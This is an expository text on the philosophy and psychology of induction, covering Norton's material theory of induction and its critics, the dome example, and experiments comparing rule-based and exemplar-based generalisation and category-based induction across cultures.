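Curie's inference was supported by a background fact that goes back to René Just Haüy, who studied crystals in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. He proposed that a crystal consists of tiny units, all of one shape, and that every substance has its own characteristic shape of unit, though two substances may share a very regular one such as the cube. If this were strictly true, we could deduce the crystal system of all samples of a substance from one good sample. But chemists found exceptions. Calcium carbonate, for example, occurs both as calcite and as aragonite, which have different crystal forms. Norton therefore states a weaker principle, that *generally* each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This principle supports generalizing from one sample to all, though the conclusion may be wrong because the substance may have more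 than one form.

Curie's wording reduced that risk. Chemists already knew that substances with similar chemistry often have very similar crystals, a relation called *isomorphism*, and that radium closely resembles barium. If radium chloride had several crystal forms, they could expect barium chloride to have similar ones, so her claim that their crystals match would still hold.

Norton also tries a Bayesian analysis. Let H be the hypothesis that every sample of a new salt belongs to a certain crystal system. Suppose that, if H is false, each sample independently has a probability q of belonging to that system. After n samples that all fit H, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by 1/qⁿ. If H starts at even odds, three samples raise its probability to 8/9 when q is 1/2, and to about 0.9999 when q is 1/20. With enough samples the exact value of q would hardly matter, but Curie was confident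 after very few. Norton mainly objects that the calculation can begin only after someone has chosen to describe crystals by system, and he regards that choice as the most important part of the induction.

A Bayesian can reply that the prior and q should reflect the chemistry. Norton had already accepted in 2003 that facts about a domain can determine such probabilities, producing what he calls a "mini-inductive logic" for that domain. The radium case therefore can't be used to choose between the two views, since the same chemical facts could justify either the inference directly or a choice of probabilities.

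### The argument against universal rules

*The Material Theory of Induction* argues that no rule of induction proposed so far works everywhere, and that where a rule does work, facts about the domain explain its success. It also argues that every induction goes beyond its premises and so can succeed only where the world happens to suit it.

The last argument is the strongest, and it agrees with the counting proof. It shows that every induction depends on some fact about the world, but not that different inductions depend on different facts. A single general fact, such as the uniformity of nature, might support them all. Norton objects that the world is uniform only in certain respects. A principle of uniformity is too vague to support any inference unless it specifies those respects, and then it is no longer universal. Bertrand Russell's 1948 list of postulates for science, for example, included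 one that rules out action at a distance. If all induction needed that postulate, nobody could reason inductively in a universe where distant objects act on one another directly.

Norton relies on cases for the other two arguments, one of which concerns *inference to the best explanation*. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble found that light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red in proportion to their distance. Astronomers concluded that the galaxies are moving away. They did not attribute the shift to a medium in between, because no medium known to chemistry shifts all the spectral lines in the required way. Norton thinks astronomers decided the matter from their knowledge of what could cause a red shift, without any general theory of what makes an explanation good.

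These case studies can show how a warrant worked in a successful piece of science, and they make it hard to believe that scientists judge inductions by form alone. But they can't show that no universal rule of induction exists. Norton's survey covers the main families of proposed rules, and extending its conclusion to every possible rule is itself an induction, which by his own theory needs a supporting fact about rules.

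Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, finds Norton's material theory of induction close to much scientific practice but questions whether induction is local "all the way down". People trust the *Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what they know about the two papers. A traditional philosopher can accept this and still hold that the preference derives from more general norms of reasoning. Kelly looks for those norms in cases where people have little background knowledge, citing Marc Lange's examples from astronomy and macroecology. In these examples, scientists with hardly any theory to guide them noticed a uniformity and justifiably extended it to new cases. If Lange is right, scientists sometimes rely on more than facts about the domain. Richard Dawid (2015) raised a related objection, that the material theory disallows an intuitively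 good inference. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against this objection.

A scientist who knows that X is generally true must still infer that X is true in this case, and that step looks like a universal rule. Norton replies that "generally" has a different meaning in each domain. In Curie's case, it means "unless the substance has several crystal forms". This explains why the risk of error varies between domains, but all the inferences still seem to share a step.

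### A system without probabilities

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, offers a counterexample to the claim that probability is the universal logic of induction. In his example, a small mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome. For certain shapes of dome, Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever. They also allow it to stay until any time T and then slide off in any direction, even though nothing disturbs it.

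With a suitable shape and units, the mass's outward acceleration equals √r, where r is its distance from the top along the surface. One solution is r = 0 at all times. Another is r = 0 until T and

r = (t − T)⁴/144

afterwards. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is √r, so the equation holds. At the moment T the position, speed and acceleration are all zero, so there is no initial push. The equations don't determine T, and they give no probabilities for its possible values.

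How strongly, then, does the evidence that the mass is at rest at time 0 support the hypothesis that it will start moving during some later interval? A natural suggestion is to borrow the law of radioactive decay, by which the probability that an atom has decayed by time t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ).

Under this law, an atom that has survived for an hour is as likely to decay in the next minute as a new one. The state of the dome likewise doesn't depend on how long the mass has been at rest. But calculating a probability requires a value for the time constant τ. The probability of movement within one unit of time is over 0.9999 if τ is 0.1, about 0.63 if τ is 1, and about 0.10 if τ is 10. Physics determines τ for an atom but not for the dome, so anyone who picks a value for the dome is adding a physical property that the system lacks.

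Giving equal weight to equal stretches of time doesn't help. The weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so they aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense. They would also make movement between times 2 and 4 twice as likely as movement between times 1 and 2, and nothing in the physics supports that.

Norton concludes that the evidence supports only three verdicts: necessary, impossible and possible. Movement in the first 10 seconds is possible, and so is movement in the first 100. Probabilities for two separate intervals would add up to the probability for the combined interval, but here all three get the same value, "possible".

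A Bayesian could reproduce these verdicts by choosing any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and reading them all as "possible". Norton thinks this turns probability into a calculating device, since the particular numbers no longer mean anything. A subjective Bayesian could treat the numbers as personal opinion, but Norton replies that the three verdicts already separate opinion from what the evidence supports.

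If the physics of the dome is complete, as Norton stipulates, his criticism of precise probabilities is persuasive. He says it doesn't matter whether such domes exist, because deductive logic applies to them and a universal inductive logic should too. That is a fair reply to the claim that probability fits every conceivable problem, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that probability fits every problem people actually meet. The example is also less damaging to the idea of universal rules in general. For both the atom and the dome, Norton follows the advice to match inductive support to the physics, and this advice isn't specific to any domain. But like "use whatever bias suits the domain", it yields no prediction until someone supplies the facts.

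### The regress of facts

Norton also claims that his theory escapes Hume's problem. Someone who justifies a universal rule by its past success needs a second rule to draw that conclusion, a third to justify the second, and so on. Nobody carries out such inductions on inductions. If facts license inductions instead, justification leads from facts about elements to facts about atoms and then to the experiments behind them, and tracing such a chain is a normal part of science.

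*For universal rules, against induction* (Worrall, 2010) argues that Norton's local inductions must involve general principles if they are sound, and that the need to justify these principles threatens to bring back the problem of induction. For instance, the claim that samples of an element are generally alike is itself a generalisation from experience. Worrall prefers a sophisticated version of the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists test a hypothesis by deducing consequences from it and checking them.

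Norton had criticised the crude version of that method in 2003. Suppose someone measures a triangle and finds that its angles add up to 180°. Euclidean geometry entails this result, but so does Euclidean geometry combined with Freud's psychology, so the measurement seems to support Freud's psychology as well. We need some connection between triangles and parallel lines if the measurement is to support Euclid's claims about parallels without also supporting Freud's psychology. Norton uses the factual assumption that space has the same curvature everywhere. A defender of Worrall's position would have to find restrictions that work without such assumptions.

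Kelly makes the regress more precise. He argues that, on Norton's theory, we can learn something by induction only if we already know the relevant material postulate. Just before anyone had any inductive knowledge, people knew only what they had observed, what followed from it deductively, and perhaps some truths that don't depend on experience. Norton is an empiricist and doesn't rely on truths of that last kind. The observations and their deductive consequences include nothing general enough to support an inference beyond what was observed, so the first induction could never take place.

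Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, answers drafts of both papers. He doubts that there ever was a first induction, and he denies that pure observations come before all general knowledge. He says one must already know something general about balls and colours to understand "the ball is red". Kelly replies that being able to sort red things from others isn't the same as knowing that some generalisation is true.

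Norton also compares science to an arch, whose stones hold one another up once the builders have removed the scaffolding, rather than a tower, where each stone rests only on those below it. The scaffolding stands for conjectures that scientists later replace with evidence. For example, Newton's law of gravity gives astronomers a reason to fit ellipses to the observed positions of Venus. The planets' closed elliptical orbits in turn support the law, because a force that didn't weaken with the square of the distance would make the orbits slowly rotate.

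The arch is a better picture of mature science than the tower, but it doesn't show which arch is right. Norton admits that different systems of belief, each with its own inductive practices, could rest on the same observations. He expects the alternatives to become fewer as the systems expand and come to cover the same domain, as when a conspiracy theorist's reasoning fails in everyday life. This may eliminate many rivals, but it can't eliminate a grue-like system that agrees with ours about everything observed so far and differs only about the future.

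Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, finds two theories in Norton's work. In the first, a fact justifies an induction whether or not anyone knows the fact, while in the second, the reasoner must know it. As Kelly had pointed out, the first makes Hume's problem too easy, since someone who believes in universal rules could equally say that a rule is justified if the world happens to suit it. The second leads to Kelly's regress. Skeels concludes that neither version solves Hume's problem. In a 2020 note, Norton separates the question of whether an induction is legitimate from the question of whether we know it is. A true fact makes the induction legitimate, but to know that it is legitimate we must be assured of the fact. The second question is more pressing for someone choosing between hypotheses. Kelly doesn't think that failing to solve Hume's problem is a good reason to reject the material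 theory, since he wouldn't require any account of induction to solve it.

### Simplicity and local facts

Norton treats simplicity as a stand-in for facts about the domain. When a straight line and a quadratic curve fit the data about equally well, we usually choose the line because it is simpler. But whether a law is a straight line depends on the variables. The distance a stone falls from rest, ignoring air resistance, is a quadratic function of time, but it is a straight line when plotted against the square of the time. The usual order of linear, quadratic and cubic functions is not special either. A scientist studying growth would prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fitted equally well, even though the exponential is equivalent to a polynomial with infinitely many terms. According to Norton, we choose variables and functions that we think match the processes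 at work, and call the result simple.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* uses the theorems about simple classes to defend two norms of simplicity that don't depend on such beliefs. One is to keep the class of hypotheses simple. The other is to accept a somewhat worse fit to the data in exchange for simplicity when the class is complex, as structural risk minimisation does.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a physicist has ten rough measurements of a falling stone. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten points, errors included, and under the norms that is a reason not to choose it, whatever the physicist believes about falling bodies. But the norms give no reason to prefer straight lines in time to straight lines in the square of time, because each class has two adjustable numbers. Choosing between them in advance requires some physics. The guarantees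 behind the norms also hold only if the measurements are independent and come from the same source as future cases. Whether they do depends on the design of the experiment, which Norton would count as another local fact.

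## Experiments on people: rules and remembered examples

Scientists like Marie Curie know a great deal about their subject before they generalise, so it is hard to tell from case studies how much they rely on that knowledge and how much on a general habit of reasoning. Psychologists can reduce this problem by making up the subject matter. They have everyone learn the same examples of a fictional substance or category, then ask about new cases. If people all used one inductive procedure and had little relevant knowledge, their answers should be much alike.

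In many of these experiments, the answers fall into two broad patterns. A *rule learner* generalises from a rule that covers all the examples, while an *exemplar learner* generalises by similarity to remembered examples. *Individual Differences in Student Learning* illustrates exemplar learning with chemistry students drawing Lewis structures, which are diagrams of the bonds and electrons in a molecule. A student can memorise the worked examples and rely on them in the exam, or look for the principles behind them.

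### Learning a V-shaped relation

In a *function-learning* experiment, people learn by trial and error to predict one quantity from another. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, used a task that Mark McDaniel and his colleagues had developed. Participants imagine that they work for NASA and are studying an organism from Mars, which absorbs a substance called Zebon and releases another called Beros. A bar on the screen shows the amount of Zebon, x. The participant predicts the amount of Beros, y, and then sees the correct answer, which is

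y = 229.2 − 2.197x when x is below 100, and
y = −210 + 2.197x when x is above 100.

On a graph this is a V with its lowest point at about x = 100. The training inputs are the 20 odd numbers between 80 and 120. Each appears ten times, and the correct outputs all lie between about 12 and 51.

The participants then answer 49 questions without feedback. Fifteen of the inputs are even numbers between 80 and 120 and test *interpolation*, or prediction inside the trained range. The other 34 lie between 50 and 75 or between 125 and 150 and test *extrapolation*, or prediction outside that range.

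Suppose the input is 140. The V rule gives −210 + 2.197 × 140, or about 98. Someone who looks for the most similar remembered example will think of 119, the highest training input, and answer 51, which is the highest answer within the trained outputs. Some people expect a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units, which falls again after 120 and reaches about 10 at 140. All three methods fit the 20 training pairs perfectly, so the choice between 98, 51 and 10 depends on the learner's inductive bias.

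Herzog and Goldwater analysed the 71 people whose average error had fallen to 11 units or less by the last block of training. They counted someone as a rule learner if the 95% confidence interval for the person's average extrapolation error, measured from the V, lay entirely below 34.72. They applied a similar test for the zigzag, with a limit of 24.09, and called everyone else an exemplar learner. By these tests, 16 people followed the V, 12 followed the zigzag and 43 (61%) were exemplar learners.

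The cut-off turns a matter of degree into two labels. If the test inputs are evenly spread, someone who always answers 51 is wrong by about 41 units on average and counts as an exemplar learner. Someone whose answers go only a third of the way from 51 to the correct value, such as 67 for an input of 140, is wrong by about 27 units on average and counts as a rule learner.

### Extending a curve

An experiment by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), reported in *Extrapolation*, had already shown differences of this kind. They asked 108 students to predict how strongly various doses of an unknown substance would arouse people. The correct answers followed a straight line for 36 students, an exponential curve for another 36 and a quadratic curve for the rest. Training covered doses from 30 to 70, and the test covered most of the scale from 0 to 100.

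By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by an average of only 2.4 units on a scale of 250, and their average error on new doses inside the trained range was 3.2. Outside that range, every student in the straight-line and exponential groups continued in the right general direction. In the quadratic group, 29 students (81%) extended the curve at both ends, five (14%) extended it only at the low end, and two (6%) gave flat answers close to the outputs they had learned. Tests inside the trained range alone would not have revealed these differences.

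Flat answers were therefore far rarer among these students than among Herzog and Goldwater's online participants. The two studies differ in the shape of the curve, the scoring and the participants, so neither gives a general estimate of how many people are exemplar learners.

The students also made systematic errors when they extrapolated. On average their answers were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. The quadratic formula was

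y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12,

which gives 77 for a dose of 10. A student who copied the answer for the nearest trained dose, 30, would say 177. DeLosh and his co-authors proposed a model, EXAM, that lies between rule and memory. It stores the training pairs, finds the stored input closest to the new one, and extends a straight line through neighbouring pairs. If the two lowest trained doses were 30 and 32, with outputs of about 177 and 183, the line would reach about 113 at a dose of 10. That is well below the copied answer, but too high, as the students' answers were.

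DeLosh and colleagues compared EXAM with three other models by setting each model's parameters from the last 50 training trials and then predicting the students' test answers. A model that learned a polynomial formula reproduced the straight line and the quadratic exactly, so it didn't predict the students' errors. Another formula-based model made errors that didn't match the students'. A purely associative model hardly went beyond the trained outputs. EXAM came closest to the students' answers overall, although it was less accurate at the low end of the straight line.

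EXAM's success makes the V-shaped task harder to interpret. The arms of the V are straight, so a person who remembers only that 117 goes with 47 and 119 with 51 can extend the line through those two points and, for an input of 140, come close to the full rule's answer of 98. The test can show that someone went beyond the trained outputs, but not whether that person had a rule for the whole V or worked from two remembered examples.

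People extend curves even when nobody tells them to look for a relation. In a second experiment, DeLosh and his co-authors told 24 students only to learn each pair as it appeared. The students' average extrapolations were almost the same as before.

### From curves to categories

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, tested whether a person's approach to function learning carries over to other tasks. They labelled people as rule or exemplar learners by how they extrapolated, then gave them categories to learn. When classifying new cases, rule learners were less likely than exemplar learners to be swayed by idiosyncratic features of the training examples. In a further study, people first learned a category based on an abstract idea. Rule learners then did well on a new categorisation task, but exemplar learners did not.

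Little and McDaniel designed two category tasks that work on the same principle as the V. In the letter-string task, the names of animals end in "k" and the names of plants end in "t", though nobody tells the participants this. *A Special Issue Introduction*, a review of educational research, gives as examples "blasimark", an animal, and "spaksvot", a plant. The critical test is a new string such as "blasimart". The last letter makes it a plant, but it looks almost the same as a known animal. People who said they had been memorising tended to call it an animal.

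In the shape task, a pair of shapes is a "blicket" if the two have the same form or the same colour, and a "dax" if they share neither. The rule concerns a relation between the shapes, so no single shape or colour determines the category. Some test pairs look like trained members of one category but belong to the other. In both tasks, people's classifications matched what they said about their approach, which suggests that they were at least partly aware of it.

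When Herzog and Goldwater repeated these tasks, 36 of 82 people (44%) were rule learners on the shapes and 20 of 80 (25%) on the letter strings. Everyone in the analysis had classified at least 75% of the items correctly in the last training block. People can thus learn the same examples to a similar standard and still classify new cases differently. This is evidence against the strongest form of the descriptive claim, that everyone ranks hypotheses in the same order.

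The difference may matter outside the laboratory. Herzog and Goldwater describe studies of university biology and chemistry courses in which McDaniel and his colleagues used the V-shaped task to identify rule and exemplar learners. The two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen, but rule learners did better on questions that required applying that material to something new. These are correlations, so the approach to learning may not have caused the better results.

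### A common factor across five tasks

A link between two tasks is weak evidence of a general tendency, because it may reflect something specific to those tasks. Herzog and Goldwater therefore gave 96 people, recruited online, five tasks that distinguish using rules from relying on remembered examples, and three that measure *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Completing all eight took about two and a half hours.

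Besides the V-shaped, shape and letter-string tasks, the experiments included a *patterning* task about foods and allergic reactions. Two foods that each cause a reaction alone cause none when eaten together, and two foods that are each safe alone cause a reaction when eaten together. Participants learn, for example, that bananas and avocados each cause a reaction, and later judge the two together for the first time. A rule learner expects no reaction, while an exemplar learner expects one.

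The fifth task, *picture-mapping*, involves no training. Participants see two scenes, one with a highlighted item, and choose the item in the other scene that goes with it. For example, if the highlighted figure is giving food, they can choose a figure in the other scene that looks similar or the one that is giving food there. Choosing by role counts as a relational match.

The working-memory tasks ask people to remember letters or positions while they check sums, sentences or the symmetry of patterns.

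Herzog and Goldwater then ran a *principal components analysis*, which finds a small number of dimensions that account for much of the variation in people's scores. A task's *loading* shows how strongly its scores are related to a dimension. They found two dimensions, one for strategy and one for working memory. The patterning task fitted poorly, so they repeated the analysis without it.

| Strategy task | People analysed | Rule learners | Strategy loading, all tasks | Strategy loading, without patterning |
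|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped function | 71 | 28 (39%) | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| Shape categories | 82 | 36 (44%) | 0.739 | 0.730 |
| Letter strings | 80 | 20 (25%) | 0.536 | 0.591 |
| Patterning | 86 | 32 (37%) | 0.359 | – |
| Picture-mapping | 96 | mean of 4.27 relational matches out of 10 | 0.549 | 0.574 |

In the second analysis, the two dimensions together accounted for 54% of the variation, and their correlation was only 0.029. On these results, people with a good working memory are no more likely than others to be rule learners.

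The next step was a *confirmatory factor analysis*, which tests how well a proposed set of underlying factors explains the correlations. A model with separate factors for strategy and working memory had a comparative fit index of 1.000 (0.95 or more counts as excellent) and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.000 (below 0.05 counts as close). The two figures were 0.285 and 0.226 for a model with a single factor, and 0.000 and 0.226 for a model with no factors.

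These figures are good evidence that strategy and working memory are different things, but weaker evidence that strategy is *one* thing, because neither of the rejected models divided the strategy tasks between several factors. The single-factor model's failure is also not surprising, because it used the same factor to account for the strategy tasks and for a correlation of 0.80 between two of the memory tasks. The confirmatory analysis used the same 96 people as the first analysis, so it is not an independent replication.

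The correlations between the strategy tasks are modest, ranging from −0.06 (letter strings and patterning) to 0.40 (the V and the shapes), and only five of the ten are statistically significant. If half of all people were rule learners on each of two tasks, a correlation of 0.40, of the kind used here for yes-or-no scores, would put about 63% of people in the same group on both tasks, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing how someone handles the V therefore helps a little in predicting how they will handle the shapes.

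Herzog and Goldwater also simulated samples of 50 to 400 people, and more than three-quarters of the simulations at each sample size favoured two components. But they generated the simulated data from the correlations in their own sample, and they acknowledge that if that sample is unrepresentative, the simulations will be misleading too.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether rule learners have more working memory. McDaniel and his colleagues found that they did on the V-shaped task, and another team found the same with patterning, but at least three papers on category learning found no link. Herzog and Goldwater are confident that strategy and working memory are distinct, but less confident that they are entirely unrelated.

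### Looking for a rule and finding one

A person who memorises examples may have intended to from the start, or may have looked for a rule and failed to find one. Part-way through the study, Herzog and Goldwater noticed that some participants described looking for a rule and failing, so they added a question about this. Of the 44 people who answered it for the shape task, 39 had tried to find a rule and 22 had succeeded. For letter strings, 31 of 44 had tried and 12 had succeeded. On the patterning task, six of 47 said they had found the rule more or less by accident.

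So most people began by looking for a rule, at least in these tasks. Many of the people the tests label exemplar learners may also have preferred rules at first, and may differ from rule learners only in whether they found one. In that case the common factor would partly measure skill at finding rules rather than a preference for them. Working memory doesn't seem to explain that skill. Herzog and Goldwater measured no other cognitive capacity, but they suggest that flexibility, planning or the ability to monitor one's own thinking might be involved. General reasoning ability is also an obvious candidate. They describe an earlier study, by Goldwater and other colleagues, in which a standard test of reasoning ability predicted how accurately people learned categories but not whether they used a relational rule.

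Alternatively, people may keep using whatever approach they used first. Herzog and Goldwater varied the order of the tasks, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because each person could still carry an approach from the first task to the next. They admit that they can't easily exclude it with their data, but think the links to exam results and study habits make it less plausible.

### When people change strategy

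*Function estimation*, a study of how people draw functions by hand, describes the two styles of extrapolation as an apparently stable difference between people. Herzog and Goldwater use the more cautious term "focal orientation" and do not claim to have found traits like those in personality research, because a simple instruction can apparently switch people from one strategy to the other. For instance, prompting people to compare examples helps them find the relation the examples share.

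The order of the examples can also matter. In the earlier study by Goldwater and his colleagues, people could learn categories from either colour patterns or a spatial relation between the parts. The researchers used the letter-string task to identify rule and exemplar learners. Rule learners picked up the relation when consecutive examples had a 75% chance of belonging to the same category, but relied on colour when the chance was 25%. Exemplar learners relied on colour in both conditions. This supports the idea that rule learners compare one example with the next, but it also shows the same people generalising differently as conditions change.

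People may also switch during a single task. Herzog and Goldwater cite a study that followed learners block by block and found that some changed approach depending on how well their first one was working. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people used rules when the examples were easy to confuse and remembered them individually when they were distinctive. It proposes that learners begin with rules and gradually discover features that let them tell the examples apart.

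The number of examples has less consistent effects. According to Herzog and Goldwater, category learners shift their emphasis between rules and examples depending on the size of the training set. DeLosh and his colleagues expected something similar in function learning, since 50 pairs are harder to memorise than 8. They gave each group 8, 20 or 50 different inputs over 200 trials and found no reliable effect on extrapolation.

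None of this rules out a stable tendency, since a person can have a usual approach and abandon it when it fails. But a single session can't show whether a tendency is stable. Researchers would have to test the same people again after months or years, under conditions that push them towards the other approach.

### Knowing a rule without applying it

The usual scoring assumes that anyone who has learned a rule will use it. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, tested that assumption with 511 people. Participants predicted the size of three bacterial cultures that shrank faster and faster. The number of bacteria at time x was

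y = 1500 − e^(a(x + 50) + 2),

with a different value of a for each culture. They saw the correct figures at eight times from 5 to 40, and then predicted five more, from 45 to 65. They also chose the picture that best showed the culture's development from two straight lines, two exponential curves and two bell-shaped curves.

When a is 0.045, there are about 1,161 bacteria at time 35 and 1,076 at time 40. For time 65, someone who expects no further change predicts 1,076, and someone who extends the line through the last two points predicts about 649. The correct figure is about 194, and an answer counts as evidence of a rule only if it is closer to the curve than the straight line is. Said and Fischer class extending the line as an exemplar-based approach, but someone who did the same on the V-shaped task would be classed as a rule learner.

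Fewer than 20% of the predictions met the standard for a rule, but more than half of the pictures people chose had the correct shape. Even among people whose predictions were flat, 46% chose an exponential curve, as did 61% of those who extended a straight line.

The picture test is easier, though, because a random guess among three shapes is right a third of the time. If everyone who didn't know the shape guessed at random, about a fifth of the people with flat predictions and two-fifths of those who extended a line knew it. Only 65% of the most accurate predictors picked the right shape, so the picture test must also miss some understanding.

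A second experiment, with 660 people, removed the advantage of guessing. Some participants typed their predictions as numbers, and others drew the curve by clicking on a grid. For the two cultures tested, 19% and 17% of those who typed numbers counted as rule learners, compared with 50% and 57% of those who drew. Letting some of the number group see all their earlier answers on the same page made no difference. The drawing figures depend heavily on the criterion. If the curve had to become steeper at every step, only 20% and 29% passed, which leaves drawing with almost no advantage for the first culture and some for the second.

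Said and Fischer suggest that people may make mistakes in turning a rule into numbers, or deliberately choose a simpler line. They also cite category experiments in which people kept classifying by similarity after the experimenters told them the correct rule. Similarly, on Herzog and Goldwater's shape task, 49 of 82 people could state the rule at least partly, but only 36 classified new items well enough to count as rule learners. A flat prediction or a misclassified string is therefore good evidence of how someone answered, but much weaker evidence of which hypotheses they considered or believed.

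### One process with different settings

The labels "rule learner" and "exemplar learner" suggest two separate procedures, but a single process can produce both patterns. As a simple illustration, suppose everyone answers the V-shaped task by mixing the rule's prediction with the output of the most similar remembered example. For an input of 140 the answer is

98w + 51(1 − w),

where w is the weight on the rule. A person with w = 1 answers 98, one with w = 0 answers 51, and one with w = 0.5 answers 74.5. Everybody uses the same formula, and the difference between them is in one number, which might depend on the person, the task or the instructions.

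Researchers have built more realistic models of this kind. In EXAM, a learner recalls the pairs from memory and uses a rule to extend the line. In another model, POLE, people store links between inputs and simple linear functions and retrieve whichever function suits the new input. Herzog and Goldwater also point to a model by Jones and Love that groups similar examples into clusters, and to a Bayesian model by Lee and Vanpaemel. The Bayesian model treats rules and examples as two ends of a scale. A remembered example amounts to a very local rule, such as "inputs near 119 give about 51", while the V's right-hand arm is a rule for every input above 100. Whether a learner ends up with a local rule or a broad one depends on the structure of the task.

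Some people may do more than adjust a weight. EXAM, POLE and the polynomial models all assume that people learn gradually. In an older theory by Berndt Brehmer, people first search for a suitable kind of rule and then work out its details, so their predictions should improve suddenly when they find the right kind. Seow repeated the 2014 function-learning experiment and found such a jump in some participants. The evidence is preliminary, but a common process that covers these learners would need to include both a search for rules and memory for examples.

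Whether such a process would save the descriptive claim depends on how much the claim lets people differ. If it says that everyone who sees the same examples prefers the same hypothesis, the different answers to "blasimart" count strongly against it. If it lets each person put a different weight on rules, those answers are compatible with it, and testing it would require measuring a person's weight in one task and using it to predict their answers in another. The modest correlations between Herzog and Goldwater's tasks suggest that one fixed weight per person would predict those answers only roughly.

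## Experiments on people: knowledge, culture and the order of examples

Rule learners and exemplar learners gave different answers about invented organisms, but everyday generalisation usually concerns familiar things, and people use what they know about animals, materials and causes. Psychologists study this with questions such as whether wolves have a certain vein if hyenas do. The property is usually *blank*, meaning plausible but unfamiliar, so people have to rely on what they know about the animals.

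### Similarity and coverage

In the first study of this kind, by Lance Rips in 1975, people imagined an island where every member of one species had a new contagious disease, then estimated how many members of other species would have it. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, reports that people generalised more readily when the two species were similar, as with rabbits and dogs, than when they were less similar, as with rabbits and bears. They also drew stronger conclusions when the species with the disease was typical, so bluejays supported stronger conclusions about other birds than geese did. The typicality of the species in the conclusion made no difference.

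In 1990 Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, turned such findings into the *similarity-coverage model*. It calculates the strength of an argument from two quantities. Similarity is the resemblance between the animal in the conclusion and whichever premise animal is most like it. If hyenas and cows have the vein, the similarity for wolves comes from hyenas. To find the coverage, take the smallest category that includes all the animals mentioned, score each member by its similarity to the nearest premise animal, and average the scores. The strength is then

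a × similarity + (1 − a) × coverage,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from person to person.

Suppose the only mammals are jaguars, leopards, mice and rats. The similarity between the two cats is 0.9, between the two rodents 0.8, and between any cat and any rodent 0.2. If jaguars and leopards have a protein, the four mammals score 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the coverage is 0.6. If jaguars and mice have it, the scores are 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.8, so the coverage is 0.925. The second pair therefore gives more support to the conclusion that all mammals have the protein, and most American students agree. Psychologists call this the *diversity* effect.

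If the model were right and the similarity between any two animals were fixed, everyone who agreed on how similar the animals were would rank conclusions in much the same order, whatever the property.

### Similar in what respect?

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, showed that which inferences people find stronger depends on the property. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, describe some of the materials, which used whales, bears and tuna. Whales resemble bears in anatomy and tuna in behaviour. People generalised more strongly from bears to whales when the property was a liver with two chambers that act as one than when it was travelling in a zig-zag. They generalised more strongly from tuna to whales when the property was travelling in a zig-zag.

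A single measure of similarity cannot produce this reversal, because if whales were more like bears than like tuna, bears would be the better guide to both livers and zig-zag movement. When Heit and Rubinstein compared people's inferences with ratings of similarity, both anatomical and behavioural similarity influenced inferences about behaviour, but only anatomical similarity influenced inferences about anatomy.

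How far people generalise from one case also depends on the kind of thing and the property involved. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and his colleagues, which Heit reviews, people learned that one sample of an invented substance, floridium, conducted electricity, and that one member of an invented tribe, the Barratos, was obese. They concluded that most or all floridium conducts electricity but were unwilling to say the same about obesity among the Barratos. Norton's contrast between bismuth and wax has the same pattern. The participants knew nothing about floridium, so they must have relied on a more general belief that samples of a substance vary less than people do.

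The experimenters in these cases relied on knowledge that people already had, but Bob Rehder supplied the knowledge himself. He told some participants that a kehoe ant, an invented species, is immobile in cold weather because it has thick blood. Lombrozo and Gwynne report that these participants expected other ants with thick blood to be immobile too. This one causal fact outweighed overall similarity, since the number of other features the ants shared hardly mattered.

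Lombrozo and Gwynne then tested whether the way people explain a property affects how they generalise it, even when everyone has the same facts. In their first experiment, 252 people read about invented plants, animals and artefacts. One plant, the narp, has a speckled pattern that is caused by the XP2 gene and attracts pollinating butterflies. Participants explained the pattern and then judged whether other plants would share its further properties, such as high contrast. Those who explained the pattern by its function were more likely to generalise to plants whose patterns had the same function. Those who explained it by its cause showed a weaker tendency to generalise to plants whose patterns had the same cause. In a second experiment, sample explanations of one kind led people to explain and generalise in that way. Samples about artefacts influenced judgments about organisms about as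 much as samples about organisms did. People's preferences among hypotheses can therefore change without any change in what they know.

These experiments are evidence against a single ranking of hypotheses for all properties, but they are compatible with a single procedure whose input includes the property and what a person knows about it.

### Diverse evidence among the Itzaj Maya

Nearly all the early studies used students at American universities. In a study published in 1997, Alejandro López and his colleagues compared students at the University of Michigan with the Itzaj Maya, who live in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala and know its plants and animals very well. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes the study.

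Participants first sorted cards for local mammals by "putting the things together that go together by nature", and then combined and divided the groups to build a classification. The researchers used these classifications to measure similarity, so each population's problems followed its own view of which animals are alike. For example, they asked the students whether all the other mammals on an island had the disease of wolves and deer, the more diverse pair, or the disease of wolves and coyotes. The students chose the more diverse pair on 96% of trials, while the Itzaj chose it on 35%, which was significantly below chance.

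The Itzaj had no difficulty with hypothetical questions, and they answered problems about similarity and typicality just as the students did. They also understood the value of a varied sample. When they imagined checking bags of corn before buying them, they preferred two cobs from different bags to two from the same bag. Coley and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from several bags may involve different reasoning from sampling from several species.

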